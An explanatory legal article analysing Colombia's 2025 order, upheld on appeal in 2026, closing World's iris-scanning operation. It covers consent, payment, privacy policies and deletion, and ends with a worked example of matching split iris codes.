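# Colombia's order closing Worldcoin's iris-scanning operation

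## World's arrival in Colombia and the charges of August 2024

In October 2025 Colombia's Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), the regulator for consumer protection, competition and personal data, ordered World Foundation and Tools for Humanity Corporation to permanently close their iris-scanning operation in the country and delete the data they had collected there. The SIC upheld the order in full on 18 June 2026, according to the business news site Finance Colombia. Radio Santa Fe's *SuperIndustria confirma cierre definitivo en Colombia de World Foundation* (2026) reports that the two companies have no further administrative appeal.

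The operation belonged to World, an identity and cryptocurrency project called Worldcoin until October 2024. World offers people a way to prove online that they are human, now that software can pass for a person in most written exchanges. According to heise online's *Data protection violation*, Tools for Humanity, a private company, developed the project in 2019, and World Foundation coordinates it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is one of the founders. The cryptocurrency news site CriptoNoticias names Alex Blania as a co-creator.

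### How a person enrols

World issues a credential called a World ID, which is meant to show that its holder is a human who has enrolled only once, without revealing who that person is. Preventing repeat enrollment is the hard part. If World checked only that a living person stood in front of a camera, one person could collect a hundred credentials and let software use ninety-nine of them. World therefore relies on the iris, whose pattern differs from person to person and changes little over a lifetime.

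People enrol in front of an Orb, a silver sphere containing cameras. The Orb photographs their irises and also captures their eyes and face, as Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, noted in its proceedings over the project. Software then converts the iris image into an iris code, a string of numbers that describes the pattern. World compares this code with those of everyone already enrolled. Two photographs of the same eye rarely give identical numbers, so World looks for codes close enough to come from one eye. A close match means the person has already enrolled. Otherwise, the person receives a World ID, which is held in World App, the project's digital wallet, and can claim WLD, the project's cryptocurrency. CriptoNoticias put the value of these tokens in August 2024 at perhaps USD 20 to 30 a month, depending on the market.

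Moss (2024) reported in *Worldcoin Arrives In Cartagena, Colombia Under Ethical And Regulatory Cloud* that World has said it deletes the images after registration. But World has to compare each newcomer's code with the codes of everyone who registered earlier, so if it erased a person's code, it could not detect that person enrolling again.

A single file with millions of iris codes would attract thieves, and nobody can replace a stolen iris as they would a stolen password. World addresses this risk with multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate jointly on split data without any of them holding the whole. For example, if one number in a code is 7, a computer picks two random digits, say 4 and 8, and adds a third, 5, so that the total, 17, ends in 7. It sends one digit to each of three other computers. Each digit is random and reveals nothing about the 7 on its own, but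 the computers can still use the digits for arithmetic. If a second number is split in the same way and each computer adds its two pieces, the three results add up to a number with the same last digit as the true sum, though none of the three computers has held either original number.

Comparing iris codes also takes multiplication, which requires the computers to exchange messages, and searching a large database requires many of them. In *Large-Scale MPC*, Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) designed faster protocols for these comparisons, with World ID as one of the intended uses. With three parties, each running eight high-end graphics processors, their system made 4.29 billion comparisons a second while keeping both the new code and the stored ones protected. However, if enough of the parties pool their pieces, they can rebuild the codes.

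According to the SIC's account in *Colombia Orders Immediate, Definitive Closure of Worldcoin Operations* (Moss, 2025), World had split its iris codes in this way since May 2024. Universities and other companies were among those holding the fragments. The project called this first version SMPC (secure multi-party computation) and later moved to AMPC, in which the A stands for "anonymized". World's representatives maintained, in a letter that the AEPD quoted in 2026, that AMPC makes the data anonymous once they leave the Orb. Whether a split code is still personal data became a central dispute in the Colombian appeal.

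### The law on biometric data

Article 15 of the Colombian Constitution gives people the right to know, update and correct the information that others hold about them in databases and files, which Colombian lawyers call habeas data. The general statute on this right, Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1581 de 2012* (2012), or Law 1581, applies to any processing of personal data on Colombian territory, including collection. A scan in Bogotá therefore falls under the law even though World Foundation has its seat in the Cayman Islands.

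Article 3 defines personal data as any information that is linked to, or could be associated with, an identified or identifiable person. Article 5 defines a narrower class, sensitive data, as data that affect a person's privacy or whose misuse can lead to discrimination. Its examples include biometric data, along with ethnic origin, political orientation, religious conviction, union membership, health and sex life.

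For this class the starting point is a ban. Article 6 prohibits the processing of sensitive data except where

- the person has given explicit authorisation;
- the processing protects a vital interest of someone who is physically or legally unable to consent;
- a non-profit body with a political, philosophical, religious or trade-union purpose processes the data of its own members or regular contacts;
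- the data are necessary to establish, exercise or defend a right in court;
- the purpose is historical, statistical or scientific, and the processor takes steps to remove people's identities.

Only the exception for explicit authorisation looks like a natural fit for a project that scans members of the public and gives them a credential, so World's legal position in Colombia depended largely on the quality of the consent it obtained.

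The statute requires that consent to be prior, express and informed. Under article 12, whoever asks for it must explain clearly what will happen to the data and why, what rights the person has, and how to reach the organisation responsible. If the questions concern sensitive data, the organisation must also say that the person is free not to answer. It must keep proof that it gave all this information. Article 7 bans the processing of minors' data unless the data are public, and World admitted only adults.

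Article 6 of Decree 1377 of 2013, which implements the statute, also prohibits making an activity conditional on a person's supplying sensitive data. Read literally, the rule poses a difficulty for any service that requires a biometric, such as World ID. It is less clear that the rule covers a payment, since someone who turns down the tokens loses a reward but is not obviously shut out of an activity. The SIC did eventually hold that the payment had undermined consent.

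Organisations also have duties once they hold personal data. Under article 17, an organisation that decides how to use the data must keep them secure, adopt internal policies and procedures, deal with queries and complaints, and follow the SIC's instructions. Article 18 sets out a similar but shorter list for an organisation that only processes data on another's behalf. The statute requires queries to be answered within ten working days and complaints within fifteen, with a short extension available for each.

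The SIC enforces all this through its data protection division, the Delegatura para la Protección de Datos Personales, which can open an investigation on its own initiative or at someone's request. A directorate of investigations makes the initial decision on sanctions and the Delegatura hears the appeal, so both stages take place within the SIC. The SIC handled more than 132,000 data protection complaints in 2024 and 2025, according to its *Informe de Empalme*, a handover report from April 2026.

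Article 23 gives the SIC four sanctions for private parties:

- fines of up to 2,000 monthly minimum wages, which it can impose again for as long as the breach lasts;
- suspension of the processing for up to six months, together with a list of corrections to make;
- temporary closure, if the suspension ends and the offender has not made those corrections;
- immediate and definitive closure of an operation that involves the processing of sensitive data.

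Article 23 allows the SIC to order definitive closure only of operations that process sensitive data. A retailer that mishandled its customers' addresses could face a fine, a suspension or a temporary closure, but not definitive closure under that article. The SIC must try suspension before temporary closure, but the article doesn't require this before definitive closure. CriptoNoticias put the maximum fine at roughly USD 570,000, a modest sum for an international technology project, so closure was a much more serious threat.

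This is also why the legal status of the iris code matters. If a split code were not personal data, it could hardly be sensitive data, and the case for permanent closure would be weaker. There would still be a case, because the Orb has to photograph an iris to produce the code, and the photograph is biometric data however briefly the Orb keeps it.

The SIC's power to have data deleted comes from a separate provision, article 21, which allows it to order whatever measures are necessary to give effect to habeas data. The SIC can therefore close an operation and also order the deletion of data already collected.

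### The launch and the charges

The sources give different dates for when World started scanning in Colombia. Biometric Update's *More Latin American regulators suspicious of Worldcoin data collection practices* says iris collection began in May 2024, while The Block's *Worldcoin faces scrutiny from Colombian authorities for alleged privacy violations* (2024) puts the launch in June. When the service opened in Cartagena on 20 August, Martin Mazza, the regional manager for Latin America at Tools for Humanity, said World had arrived in the country 45 days earlier, which would put the arrival in early July.

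May seems the best guess for when World's first scans took place. CriptoNoticias reported that the SIC had been following the project since the end of that month, and the law firm Vera Abogados wrote in Marcasur's *SIC of Colombia to Investigate Worldcoin Over Privacy Concerns* that the regulator's preliminary inquiries began when World arrived. The later dates may refer to an official launch. If May is right, World began scanning Colombians the same month that, according to the SIC, it began splitting its iris codes.

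By late August World had Orbs at 25 sites. The Block counted seven cities, including Bogotá, while CriptoNoticias named only Bogotá, Medellín and Cúcuta.

Moss wrote that the project had already drawn criticism for concentrating on poor and developing countries and regions, where it paid people a small sum to take part. Moss cited Cartagena, which has a luxurious tourist district but where most residents are poor. Critics feared that people would accept the money without understanding what they were handing over, or because they had little access to other financial and digital services. These points concern where World chose to operate and how its offer might look to someone short of cash. They do not establish who enrolled, and Moss gave no figures on participants' incomes.

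The SIC warned the public about World before it had charged anyone. In a press release that Vera Abogados quoted, it said that World was under investigation and that several jurisdictions had banned its activities. It urged Colombians to learn the consequences of giving access to their irises, because the company had not yet shown, in Colombia or anywhere else, that the practice did not collect sensitive data.

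World's record abroad was more mixed than the warning suggested. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin under fire in Colombia over potential data protection lapses* lists a ban in Hong Kong, an extended ban in Spain and a three-month suspension in Portugal. Kenya suspended the project in August 2023 but closed its investigation in June 2024 without alleging wrongdoing. Biometric Update reported that authorities in Argentina had fined the foundation 194 million pesos (about USD 210,000), partly for failing to post notice that the service was for adults only.

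The formal case in Colombia began with Resolution 46436 of 2024, a statement of charges (*pliego de cargos*) against World Foundation, then called Worldcoin Foundation, and Tools for Humanity. According to CryptoSlate, the SIC issued it on 16 August. The SIC announced it on 21 August in a post on X, which ForkLog reproduced. Under Colombian procedure, a statement of charges makes accusations but does not determine fault. The companies could respond to it but could not appeal it.

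The SIC suspected that the companies had failed to obtain explicit and informed consent before collecting people's data. It also questioned whether they had adequate policies for processing the data and keeping them secure, and whether people had a working channel for queries and complaints. Law 1581 requires all of these, and most of the requirements would apply to any business with a customer database. Moss described the resolution as addressing the collection of iris scans in exchange for cryptocurrency, but the SIC did not mention the tokens when it stated the purpose of the proceedings in its announcement. It cited sensitive data, processing policies and privacy notices, so someone who read only the announcement could have taken the case for a dispute about paperwork.

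CryptoSlate reported that the companies had received the charges, but CriptoNoticias quoted the SIC as saying that notification was still under way. This mattered later, when the companies' lawyers tried to have the proceedings annulled for improper notification.

Also on 21 August, the SIC issued *Circular 2 de 2024* (2024), its guidelines on processing personal data in AI systems.

World kept scanning and enrolling people while the SIC investigated the charges. Under article 22, the SIC imposes sanctions only once it has established a breach. By September 2025 World had registered nearly two million users in Colombia, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*, and had recently opened its largest shop in the country, in Bogotá.

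## The order of October 2025

The SIC's directorate of investigations issued Resolution 78798 on 3 October 2025, and the SIC announced it on 17 October. Both days were Fridays, so heise online's report that the SIC ordered the closure "on Friday" is easy to misdate. The report followed the announcement on X.

CryptoSlate reported that the SIC issued the charges on 16 August 2024, so the formal case had lasted thirteen and a half months by the time of the order. The preliminary inquiries began even earlier. Moss described the order as the end of a seven-month investigation but did not say which seven months he meant. He may have been counting from a later stage of the proceedings.

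The SIC refused the lawyers' request to annul the case for improper notification. The companies had already answered its official inquiries from the same email addresses, and the SIC treated those answers as notification by conduct.

In its 76-page resolution, the SIC found five violations of Law 1581. Journalists and lawyers have grouped them in different ways, partly because the findings overlap. For instance, someone who doesn't know what will happen to an iris scan also can't easily decide freely about it.

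### Payment and consent

According to Moss, the SIC held that the offer of money had "conditioned the will" of the people who enrolled and had kept them from making a "free, spontaneous, or voluntary" decision. The agency called their choice an "uninformed and premature decision". President Gustavo Petro praised the order on X, writing that people cannot hand over sensitive data simply for money without knowing how others will use it.

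Congreso de Colombia defined authorisation as "prior, express and informed", but did not include the word "free". The SIC relied instead on the principle of liberty in Colombian law, which makes processing depend on the person's consent. The implementing decree, Función Pública's *Decreto 1377 de 2013* (2013), supports this approach because it repeats the duty to tell people that they may refuse.

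The order's argument is roughly as follows. World could scan irises only with explicit authorisation, which means little unless the person can really refuse. World offered people money and did not explain clearly what it would do with their data, so they agreed because of the money. Their agreement therefore did not count as authorisation, and the general ban on processing sensitive data applied.

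The step about money is the hardest to defend. Any effective payment influences someone's decision, and people who take jobs for the wages are still thought to choose freely. If "conditioning the will" means only influencing a decision, the SIC's rule forbids every effective payment for biometric data. *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation* (Moss, 2026) quotes the SIC's statement on the appeal, which said that consent "cannot be conditioned on economic incentives that affect a person's will". The natural reading of this allows a payment too small or too incidental to sway anyone. But the SIC gave no amount or test for identifying such a payment, so a company that paid anything for biometric data in Colombia would be taking a risk.

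On a narrower reading, the SIC objected to the payment because people accepted it in place of an explanation, and a company that explained itself properly might be allowed to pay. In its announcement, the SIC linked the incentive to the lack of "clear, transparent, and simple information" about the purposes of the processing. The word "premature" also fits this reading well, but the SIC's later statement on incentives does not, since it makes no exception for people who understand the deal.

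Neither the SIC, in its public statements, nor Moss said how much Colombians received. In August 2024, CriptoNoticias had estimated USD 20 to 30 a month. In neighbouring Ecuador, World gave each user 60 tokens, worth about USD 136 at that day's price, according to Primicias' *Esto revela el iris del ojo*. That would be well over a third of a month's minimum wage in Colombia. A payment of that size could easily persuade someone short of cash to have their iris scanned, though it would matter much less to a well-paid engineer curious about the device.

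Some evidence exists about why people took part, mostly from outside Colombia. In *Investigar lo invisible*, a guide written for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, Forero (2025) cited interviews that the organisation Amarantas conducted in Chile. Most interviewees said they did not know the risks or what data the Orb processed. Their main reasons for taking part, some of them economic, had little to do with joining a network of verified humans. Forero also mapped the scanning sites in Bogotá named in the press and found places nearby where people could exchange their tokens. She suspected that World had chosen its sites partly because they were near these exchanges and in poor areas, but she did not test this against income data.

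The SIC did not necessarily need such evidence, because the companies had to keep proof of authorisation and show that people had validly agreed. CADE Project's *Colombia orders Worldcoin shutdown over biometric data violations* reported that civil society groups took a position similar to the SIC's and worried most about people in economic hardship. The companies replied that the token was optional and separate from verification.

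On 23 January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority suspended compensation, in cryptocurrency or anything similar, for any World ID created from an iris scan in Brazil, according to gov.br's *Voto 11*. The company appealed four days later. World could still scan people who wanted the credential for its own sake, and if large numbers had kept coming, it would have had a good answer to the claim that people came only for the money. Colombia's order closed the scanning operation itself, so that claim could not be tested there in the same way.

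### What World told its users

Decree 1377 requires an organisation to tell people, before or when it collects their data, which data it will collect, every specific purpose it has for them, and which of them are sensitive. The SIC found that World had processed iris images in several ways without making the steps or their purposes clear.

One simple piece of evidence was that several of the forms and processes World presented to users were in English, in a country where most people speak only Spanish. Forero found a Spanish version of the biometric consent form on World's website in 2025, but users need to understand everything they are accepting, so translating that one form was not enough.

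The Spanish form had its own problems. It said that the data "may or may not" count as personal or biometric data, depending on the law where the reader lived. Colombian law clearly classifies biometric data as sensitive, and the decree obliges the organisation to say so, but the form did not explain how Colombian law classified an iris scan. Forero also noted that World might store Colombians' images in Brazil and, if it used them for machine learning, would transfer them to the European Union and the United States. The form warned that subcontractors might not be subject to the privacy law of the user's country.

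The more serious omission was multi-party computation. World had been splitting iris codes and giving the fragments to third parties since May 2024, but according to Moss its consent forms did not mention this until December 2024. People who enrolled between those dates could not have learned from the form that universities and other companies would hold pieces of their codes.

World's failure to explain the splitting looks like a clear breach, even if the splitting made the data safer, because the statute requires an explanation of what will happen to the data as well as why. World could argue that splitting is a security technique, and that nobody expects a bank to explain its encryption before opening an account. That would be a fair point if the fragments had stayed on World's own machines, but they went to other organisations, and a person might reasonably care which ones.

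### Policies and requests

World's privacy policies had addenda, often with stricter rules, for the European Union, Japan, Argentina and Peru. There was none for Colombia. Nothing in the decree calls for an addendum as such. A single worldwide policy would do if it contained what article 13 requires, including

- the organisation's name, address, email and telephone number;
- what it will do with the data and why;
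- the person's rights, and the procedure for using them;
- the person or department that handles requests;
- the date the policy took effect and how long the database will last.

The SIC concluded that World's policies did not meet Colombian requirements when collection began. This was harder to excuse because the companies had used addenda to adapt their documents to local law elsewhere. When Forero checked in 2025, she found a separate privacy notice only for Argentina, which was consistent with the SIC's finding.

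Reports differ slightly on the next finding. Moss wrote in 2026 that the companies had no procedures for habeas data requests, while Radio Santa Fe reported that they had no "clear and effective" ones. Radio Santa Fe's version is probably more accurate, because Forero found an online form for requesting deletion or a copy of one's data, an email address for the data protection team, and a postal address in the Cayman Islands.

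The form was in English only. Forero also searched the Colombian business register and found several firms in Medellín, Montería and Bogotá with Worldcoin in their names, but they belonged to Colombian companies and none was a branch of World. Someone who had enrolled at a shop in Bogotá could not withdraw consent at any World office in the country. The decree requires a free and easily accessible way to request deletion. The web form was free, but it was hardly accessible to someone who reads only Spanish.

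### Security

The security principle in Law 1581 requires the technical, human and administrative measures needed to prevent the alteration, loss or unauthorised use of records. The SIC found that the companies had failed to demonstrate "appropriate and effective" measures for the sensitive data they collected. According to Moss, its main evidence was the company's 2021 Information Security Policy, which did not specifically cover biometric data. The policy was about three years old when World began scanning Colombians.

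This finding concerns proof. Moss reported no leak or theft of Colombian data, and an old policy document is weak evidence of how well the encryption works. Good encryption would not have been enough anyway, because the parties holding the fragments could pool them. A regulator would therefore want to know who those parties were, what contracts bound them and who checked on them. The SIC raised concerns about this.

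### Deletion and repeat enrolment

World told users in its consent forms that it would keep their iris code, or "proof of singularity", even if they asked it to delete their images. The SIC argued that World therefore never fully erased anyone's data.

World had a practical reason for keeping the iris code. If it erased the code when a user asked it to delete her data, she could return to an Orb and the search would find no match. World would then give her a second World ID and more tokens, and she could repeat the process. Splitting the code into fragments would not prevent this.

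World could reduce the damage by cancelling her old World ID whenever it erased her code, so that she never held two at once. But she could still claim the tokens repeatedly, and a website that had banned her under her first World ID would not recognise her under the second. World therefore cannot fully guarantee one enrolment per person if it also honours a right to be forgotten.

Colombian law mostly favours users who want their data deleted. The decree lets people request deletion or withdraw their authorisation at any time, unless they have a legal or contractual duty to remain in the database. World might try to create such a duty in its terms of use, but a clause that kept people in a biometric database against their will would be hard to reconcile with the rule that they need not supply sensitive data. World has a better argument under article 11, which lets an organisation keep data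 for as long as is reasonable and necessary for its purpose, because the purpose of catching repeat enrolment has no end date. Still, World relied on consent, and once someone withdraws it, it is hard to see what other legal ground World would have for keeping their data.

The SIC also complained that World had not clearly told users about this permanent retention. The forms did mention it, but the SIC may have thought that users who were offered the deletion of their images would assume that World no longer held anything taken from their eyes.

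The finding is harder to reconcile with World's announcement in April 2024, shortly before scanning began in Colombia, that people could give up their World IDs through "permanent iris code deletion". Biometric Update's *Worldcoin adds privacy protection and age restriction, criticized in LATAM* reported that this might satisfy the European right to be forgotten. The two statements may concern different requests, one to delete images and the other to leave the system altogether, or the forms used in Colombia may not have been updated to reflect the announcement. The companies apparently never cleared this up, since in June 2026 the SIC held that they had not explained how deletion worked alongside split storage and permanent checks for repeat enrolment.

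Bavaria's data protection authority also supported deletion. Its president, Michael Will, said everyone who had given World their iris data would be able to enforce their right to erasure without restriction, according to Primicias' *Nuevo revés para Worldcoin*.

### Closure and deletion

The SIC ordered the operation to close immediately and permanently, and to delete all sensitive data collected in Colombia, including every iris code, from every database, repository or server. Within a month of the order's execution, the companies had to submit a report from an outside body certifying that the data had been deleted. Moss did not mention a fine.

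Most of the faults look correctable. World could have translated its forms, written a Colombian policy and set up a Spanish-language channel for requests, and the SIC could have suspended the operation for up to six months while World made these changes. But better forms would not have made the consent of people who had already enrolled valid, which is a better explanation for the deletion order than for the permanent closure. The case for closure rests mainly on the payment and the retention of iris codes, since both were part of how World worked.

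Accounts conflict on what the closure covers. Moss wrote that it covers any operation in Colombia involving personal data. Biometric Update also described a ban on processing personal data, as did *Sanction for collecting biometric data without consent* (2025), from the law firm OlarteMoure. But Radio Santa Fe reported a closure of the operation "que involucre tratamiento de datos sensibles" (that involves the processing of sensitive data), and the law firm Castillo Grau described it similarly in Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*.

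The narrower version is more likely to be right because it repeats almost exactly the wording of article 23, which reserves definitive closure for sensitive data. Moss's account still deserves some weight, since he published the resolution alongside his article, and the SIC's own announcement on X referred to "personal data" collected through biometrics. But if the SIC did mean to ban all processing of personal data, it went beyond the sanction the statute provides.

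Under the narrow reading, World could still keep an email address or run a digital wallet for Colombians, as long as it handled no sensitive data. It is less clear whether World could offer the credential it began testing in Colombia and three other countries in 2025, which relies on a passport instead of an iris scan. Forero pointed out that passports also carry biometric data, so the closure may well cover this credential if World reads those data.

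Full deletion of the Colombian codes would also prevent World from recognising the people they came from if those people enrolled again in another country. World would have to cancel their existing World IDs to stop them from holding two.

Sources differ on how many people the deletion order affected. The SIC spoke of "thousands" of people scanned, while Biometric Update, citing data from September 2025, reported nearly two million registrations. The figures are compatible, since "thousands" sets no upper limit, and the SIC may have been relying on evidence from early in the case. Two million registrations between May 2024 and September 2025 would mean about 4,000 people a day, or some 160 at each of the 25 sites that World already had by August 2024. That is busy but feasible, and World opened more sites later. Biometric Update did not say who had compiled the data, and the total may include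 people who registered in the app but never reached an Orb, although the article described them all as having submitted their irises. Nearly two million is the better estimate, though these gaps make it uncertain.

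## The company's reply and the months under appeal

World Foundation announced that it would appeal, and it disputed most of the SIC's findings in a statement that Forbes Colombia published. Moss reported that the foundation called the order "preliminary and of the first instance" and the findings "incomplete" because they relied on outdated policies and technologies. The foundation also said that it stores no biometric data, that users confirm their consent at several stages, and that the token is separate from verification. According to Biometric Update, the foundation presented World in the statement as a way to protect Colombians from scams, identity theft and AI-driven fraud.

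### The statement and the findings

The order was a first-instance decision, since the companies could still appeal to the Delegatura, but calling it "preliminary" goes too far. The SIC had finished its investigation, weighed the evidence and chosen a sanction, and the order would have become final without any further ruling if nobody had appealed. Its first-instance status also has no bearing on whether the findings were correct.

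The complaint about outdated material is stronger. The security policy that the SIC relied on dated from 2021, and the companies had updated their consent forms ten months before the order. But Moss's account of the statement doesn't identify any newer policy that the SIC should have used instead.

Radio Santa Fe reported that the SIC judged the companies' practices at the time they collected the data, so newer documents could not help the companies' case over people who had already enrolled. The documents also would not have ended the payment or the retention of iris codes, which were the strongest grounds for closing the operation permanently.

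World says that the Orb processes the images itself and deletes them within seconds. But World still needed valid authorisation to take the images, and it kept using the split iris codes afterwards. Its claim to store no biometric data is therefore true only if those fragments are not biometric data, or if data that others hold for World do not count as stored by World. In June 2026, the SIC rejected the idea that the fragments are not biometric data.

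The Philippines' National Privacy Commission (NPC) doubted even that the images were deleted. According to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*, Tools for Humanity gave the commission no technical proof of deletion, and one consent form mentioned keeping image data for up to ten years. That period may apply only to people who agreed to let the company keep their images, but a user could easily have missed the distinction.

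Lucía Camacho, who coordinates public policy at the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, told El País that the company had told the Brazilian authorities it could not delete the information it had collected (Oquendo, 2026, *Lucía Camacho*). Camacho is a critic of the project and was summarising the company's position from memory or notes, so her wording may not be exact. If she is right, the company holds information it cannot delete and does not regard as biometric data.

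The claim about repeated consent addresses the companies' duty to keep proof that people had agreed. It does little to show that they understood, since someone who reads only Spanish would not understand an English form any better after accepting it three times. Repeated confirmation also could not supply the information missing from the forms before December 2024. The staff may not have supplied it either. Camacho said that the local operators who run the Orbs receive very general instructions and no adequate training in explaining consent, compensation or the withdrawal of data. She was describing Latin America as a whole and gave no figures for Colombia.

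World's last claim was that the token is "additional and is completely separate from the verification process". This is true in the sense that people can get a World ID and turn down the tokens. But people who came for the tokens still had to let the Orb scan them, and this troubled the SIC.

### Payment for scans in the Philippines and Brazil

Two other authorities had already ruled on payment for iris scans by the time the SIC announced its order.

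World launched in the Philippines in February 2025 and had enrolled millions of people there by October, according to Context.ph's *Altman-backed program appeals NPC ban on identity project*. The NPC's deputy commissioner, Jose Amelito Belarmino II, said World offered them tokens worth from 2,000 pesos (about USD 36) to USD 100 (Ronda, 2025, *NPC halts TFH biometrics collection*). He counted 31 Orb sites.

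In an order dated 23 September 2025 and announced in October, the NPC told Tools for Humanity to stop processing personal data in the country. It found that the tokens had put users under "undue financial pressure", so they had not consented freely. BitPinas reported that the commission relied partly on sworn affidavits from users, one of whom said they had registered only because of the promise of money. The commission also objected to rewards for referring other people, according to CoinGeek's *Philippines orders Tools for Humanity to halt data processing*.

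These affidavits are direct evidence that the token and the scan are not separate, at least for the people who signed them. No similar evidence appears in accounts of the Colombian order. A few affidavits can't show how common the motive was among millions of users, but the company would need its own evidence to show that it was rare.

The NPC later said its order was not a rejection of innovation and warned of "consent by necessity, not choice", as Daily Tribune's *NPC* (2025) reported. That warning gives a clearer reason for distrusting the payment than the SIC's phrase about conditioning people's will, because an offer is more troubling when someone cannot afford to refuse it. But by that reasoning, the same offer might be acceptable for a well-paid user and unacceptable for a poor one, whereas the commission's order covered everybody.

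The payment was only one ground for the order. The commission also found that users faced a technical, 29-page privacy notice immediately before the scan. It considered iris scanning excessive, partly because a person's physical presence at registration could already prove that they were human. This argument is weak because physical presence does not show whether someone has enrolled before.

Ryuji Wolf, World's local operator, replied that the company does not "store, sell, or purchase biometric data". World may see the tokens as a reward for joining a network rather than payment for an iris scan. But users hand over the same data and receive the same tokens either way, so the distinction does not settle whether the money swayed them.

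Wolf also called the order a "surprising reversal" that followed a change in the commission's leadership. The company said it had completed a year-long compliance process, according to Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025). BitPinas' *Inside the Worldcoin/Tools for Humanity vs NPC Standoff* reports that the country's Department of Information and Communications Technology publicly supported the project. The company planned to ask the commission to reconsider. It is unclear whether the commission has ruled on that request or whether the order still applies.

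Brazil's data protection authority had taken a narrower approach in January 2025, when it suspended the payment but not the scanning. According to Camacho, the authority reasoned that paying for personal data treats identity as a commodity, which is prohibited. It also reasoned that people with no other economic options come to rely on the payment, which therefore exploits their need.

World again argued that the incentive is optional and that anyone who doesn't want it need not download the app. This doesn't answer the objection to trading in identity, which applies even if people are free to refuse the payment. It is more relevant to the worry about vulnerable people. On that point, Camacho said that people in line gave the incentive as their reason for coming, but she did not say who had asked them or how many had answered.

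The company quickly appealed the suspension, which suggests that the token was more than "additional", though the company may have had other reasons to appeal, such as fear of a precedent. The ban was still in place in October 2025, when heise online reported on the Colombian order. At that time, a parliamentary commission in Brazil was also examining World's operations. Whether the ban remains in force at the end of 2026 is unclear.

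### Why an "immediate" closure could wait

World Foundation said that its appeals "have a suspensive effect" and that it could therefore "continue operating in a normal and legal manner". It was right about the suspensive effect, which means a decision has no force while an appeal against it is pending.

The general code of administrative procedure, Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1437 de 2011* (2011), governs procedural questions that Law 1581 does not answer. Under article 79 of the code, an administrative appeal suspends the decision being appealed. Under article 87, that decision becomes final the day after the authority notifies the parties of its ruling on the appeal, and only then can the authority enforce it. A legal commentary, *Código de Procedimiento Administrativo y de lo Contencioso Administrativo*, connects this requirement with due process and the right of defence.

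The word "immediate" in the SIC's order therefore means that the companies get no grace period once the order is final. The deadline for deletion probably also ran from the date the order became final. Moss wrote that the companies had to prove deletion within a month of the resolution "being executed", which looks like a translation of *ejecutoria*, the Spanish term for a decision becoming final.

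The commentary also explains that a decision exists even without proper notification, but cannot take effect. This helps explain why the companies' lawyers put so much effort into disputing how the SIC notified them. Camacho saw the dispute as a strategy of feigned ignorance, and pointed out that the companies had acknowledged receiving the SIC's communications for a year and a half.

Making sanctions wait for an appeal is reasonable because some are hard to reverse. If the SIC had forced the companies to delete all their Colombian iris codes and the Delegatura had then ruled in the companies' favour, they would have had to scan everyone again to restore the codes. But waiting also exposes more people to a practice that the regulator has already found unlawful. The Philippine commission gave more weight to that danger and made its order enforceable at once, citing a risk of "grave and irreparable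 injury" to users.

Article 21 of Law 1581 gives the SIC a limited power to block data temporarily when a person's request and evidence show a definite risk to that person's fundamental rights. This might have protected some people who had already enrolled, but it was not designed to stop Orbs from scanning new people. No report mentions the SIC using it.

Article 52 of the administrative code gives an authority one year to decide an appeal against a sanction, after which the law treats the appeal as successful. The SIC decided the appeal on 18 June 2026, about eight months after the original order.

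No published account appears to establish whether Orbs kept scanning in Colombia during those months. Moss and heise online reported the company's statement that it could continue, but that doesn't show that it did. Heise online also wrote that the companies "are now prohibited" from collecting Colombians' data, and Camacho spoke in February 2026 of the SIC "suspending World's operations". Both were describing the order and did not report that a shop had closed.

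World had just opened its large shop in Bogotá, so it had reason to keep operating if it could. At its earlier average of about 4,000 registrations a day, it would have added roughly a million more people in the 258 days between the two resolutions. The true number could be far lower, because the order might have scared people away or led World to scale back. The deletion order would presumably cover the data of anyone who enrolled in this period, because it applies to all sensitive data the companies had collected since they began operating.

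President Gustavo Petro welcomed the order in a post on X that began with "Excellent" and ended by saying that the companies' operations "were closed", although the order was not yet final. The SIC belongs to the executive branch, which Petro headed, and another part of the SIC would hear the appeal. His support could therefore have made the appeal look less independent, though there is no evidence that he influenced it.

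Biometric Update also noted that the order came during a dispute between Colombia and the United States, where Tools for Humanity is based. President Donald Trump had threatened to raise tariffs and stop aid. The dispute is unlikely to explain the case, because the SIC brought its charges in August 2024, before Trump returned to office.

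## The appeal decision of June 2026 and what followed

On 18 June 2026, the SIC's Delegatura rejected the companies' appeal in Resolution 45710 and upheld the October 2025 order in full. The SIC announced the decision on 7 July. Radio Santa Fe published the fullest account, but its article appears to reproduce the SIC's press release, so it gives the companies' arguments as the SIC summarised them.

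World encrypts the iris codes, splits them and spreads the pieces over separate computers. The companies mainly argued that, as a result, neither the codes nor the pieces were personal data any longer.

### How split codes reveal a match

Suppose an iris code has only four positions, and Ana enrols with the code 1, 0, 0, 1. The Orb writes each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1, which gives +1, −1, −1, +1. It then splits each value among three computers. For the first position, it picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 4, and adds it to the value once for the first computer, twice for the second and three times for the third, which gives 5, 9 and 13. If a number falls outside the range 0 to 10, the Orb adds or subtracts 11 until it fits, so 13 becomes 2. It does the same for the other three positions, using the random numbers 7, 2 and 9.

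Some months later Ana returns and tries to enrol again. This time her code comes out slightly differently, as 1, 0, 1, 1. The Orb splits it using the random numbers 3, 5, 8 and 2. Each computer multiplies its pieces of the old code by its pieces of the new one, position by position, and adds the products. The first computer gets 5×4 + 6×4 + 1×9 + 10×3 = 83, which leaves 6 after subtracting 11 seven times.

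| | Pieces of the stored code | Pieces of the new code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | 5, 6, 1, 10 | 4, 4, 9, 3 | 6 |
| Computer 2 | 9, 2, 3, 8 | 7, 9, 6, 5 | 7 |
| Computer 3 | 2, 9, 5, 6 | 10, 3, 3, 7 | 5 |

The answer is three times the first total, minus three times the second, plus the third: 18 − 21 + 5 = 2. The random numbers cancel out. Multiplying the two original codes would also give 2, because three positions agree and add 1 each, while one disagrees and subtracts 1. A stranger's code would agree with Ana's in about half the positions, for a total near 0. The system has therefore detected Ana's second attempt, although none of the three computers has had access to either of her codes.

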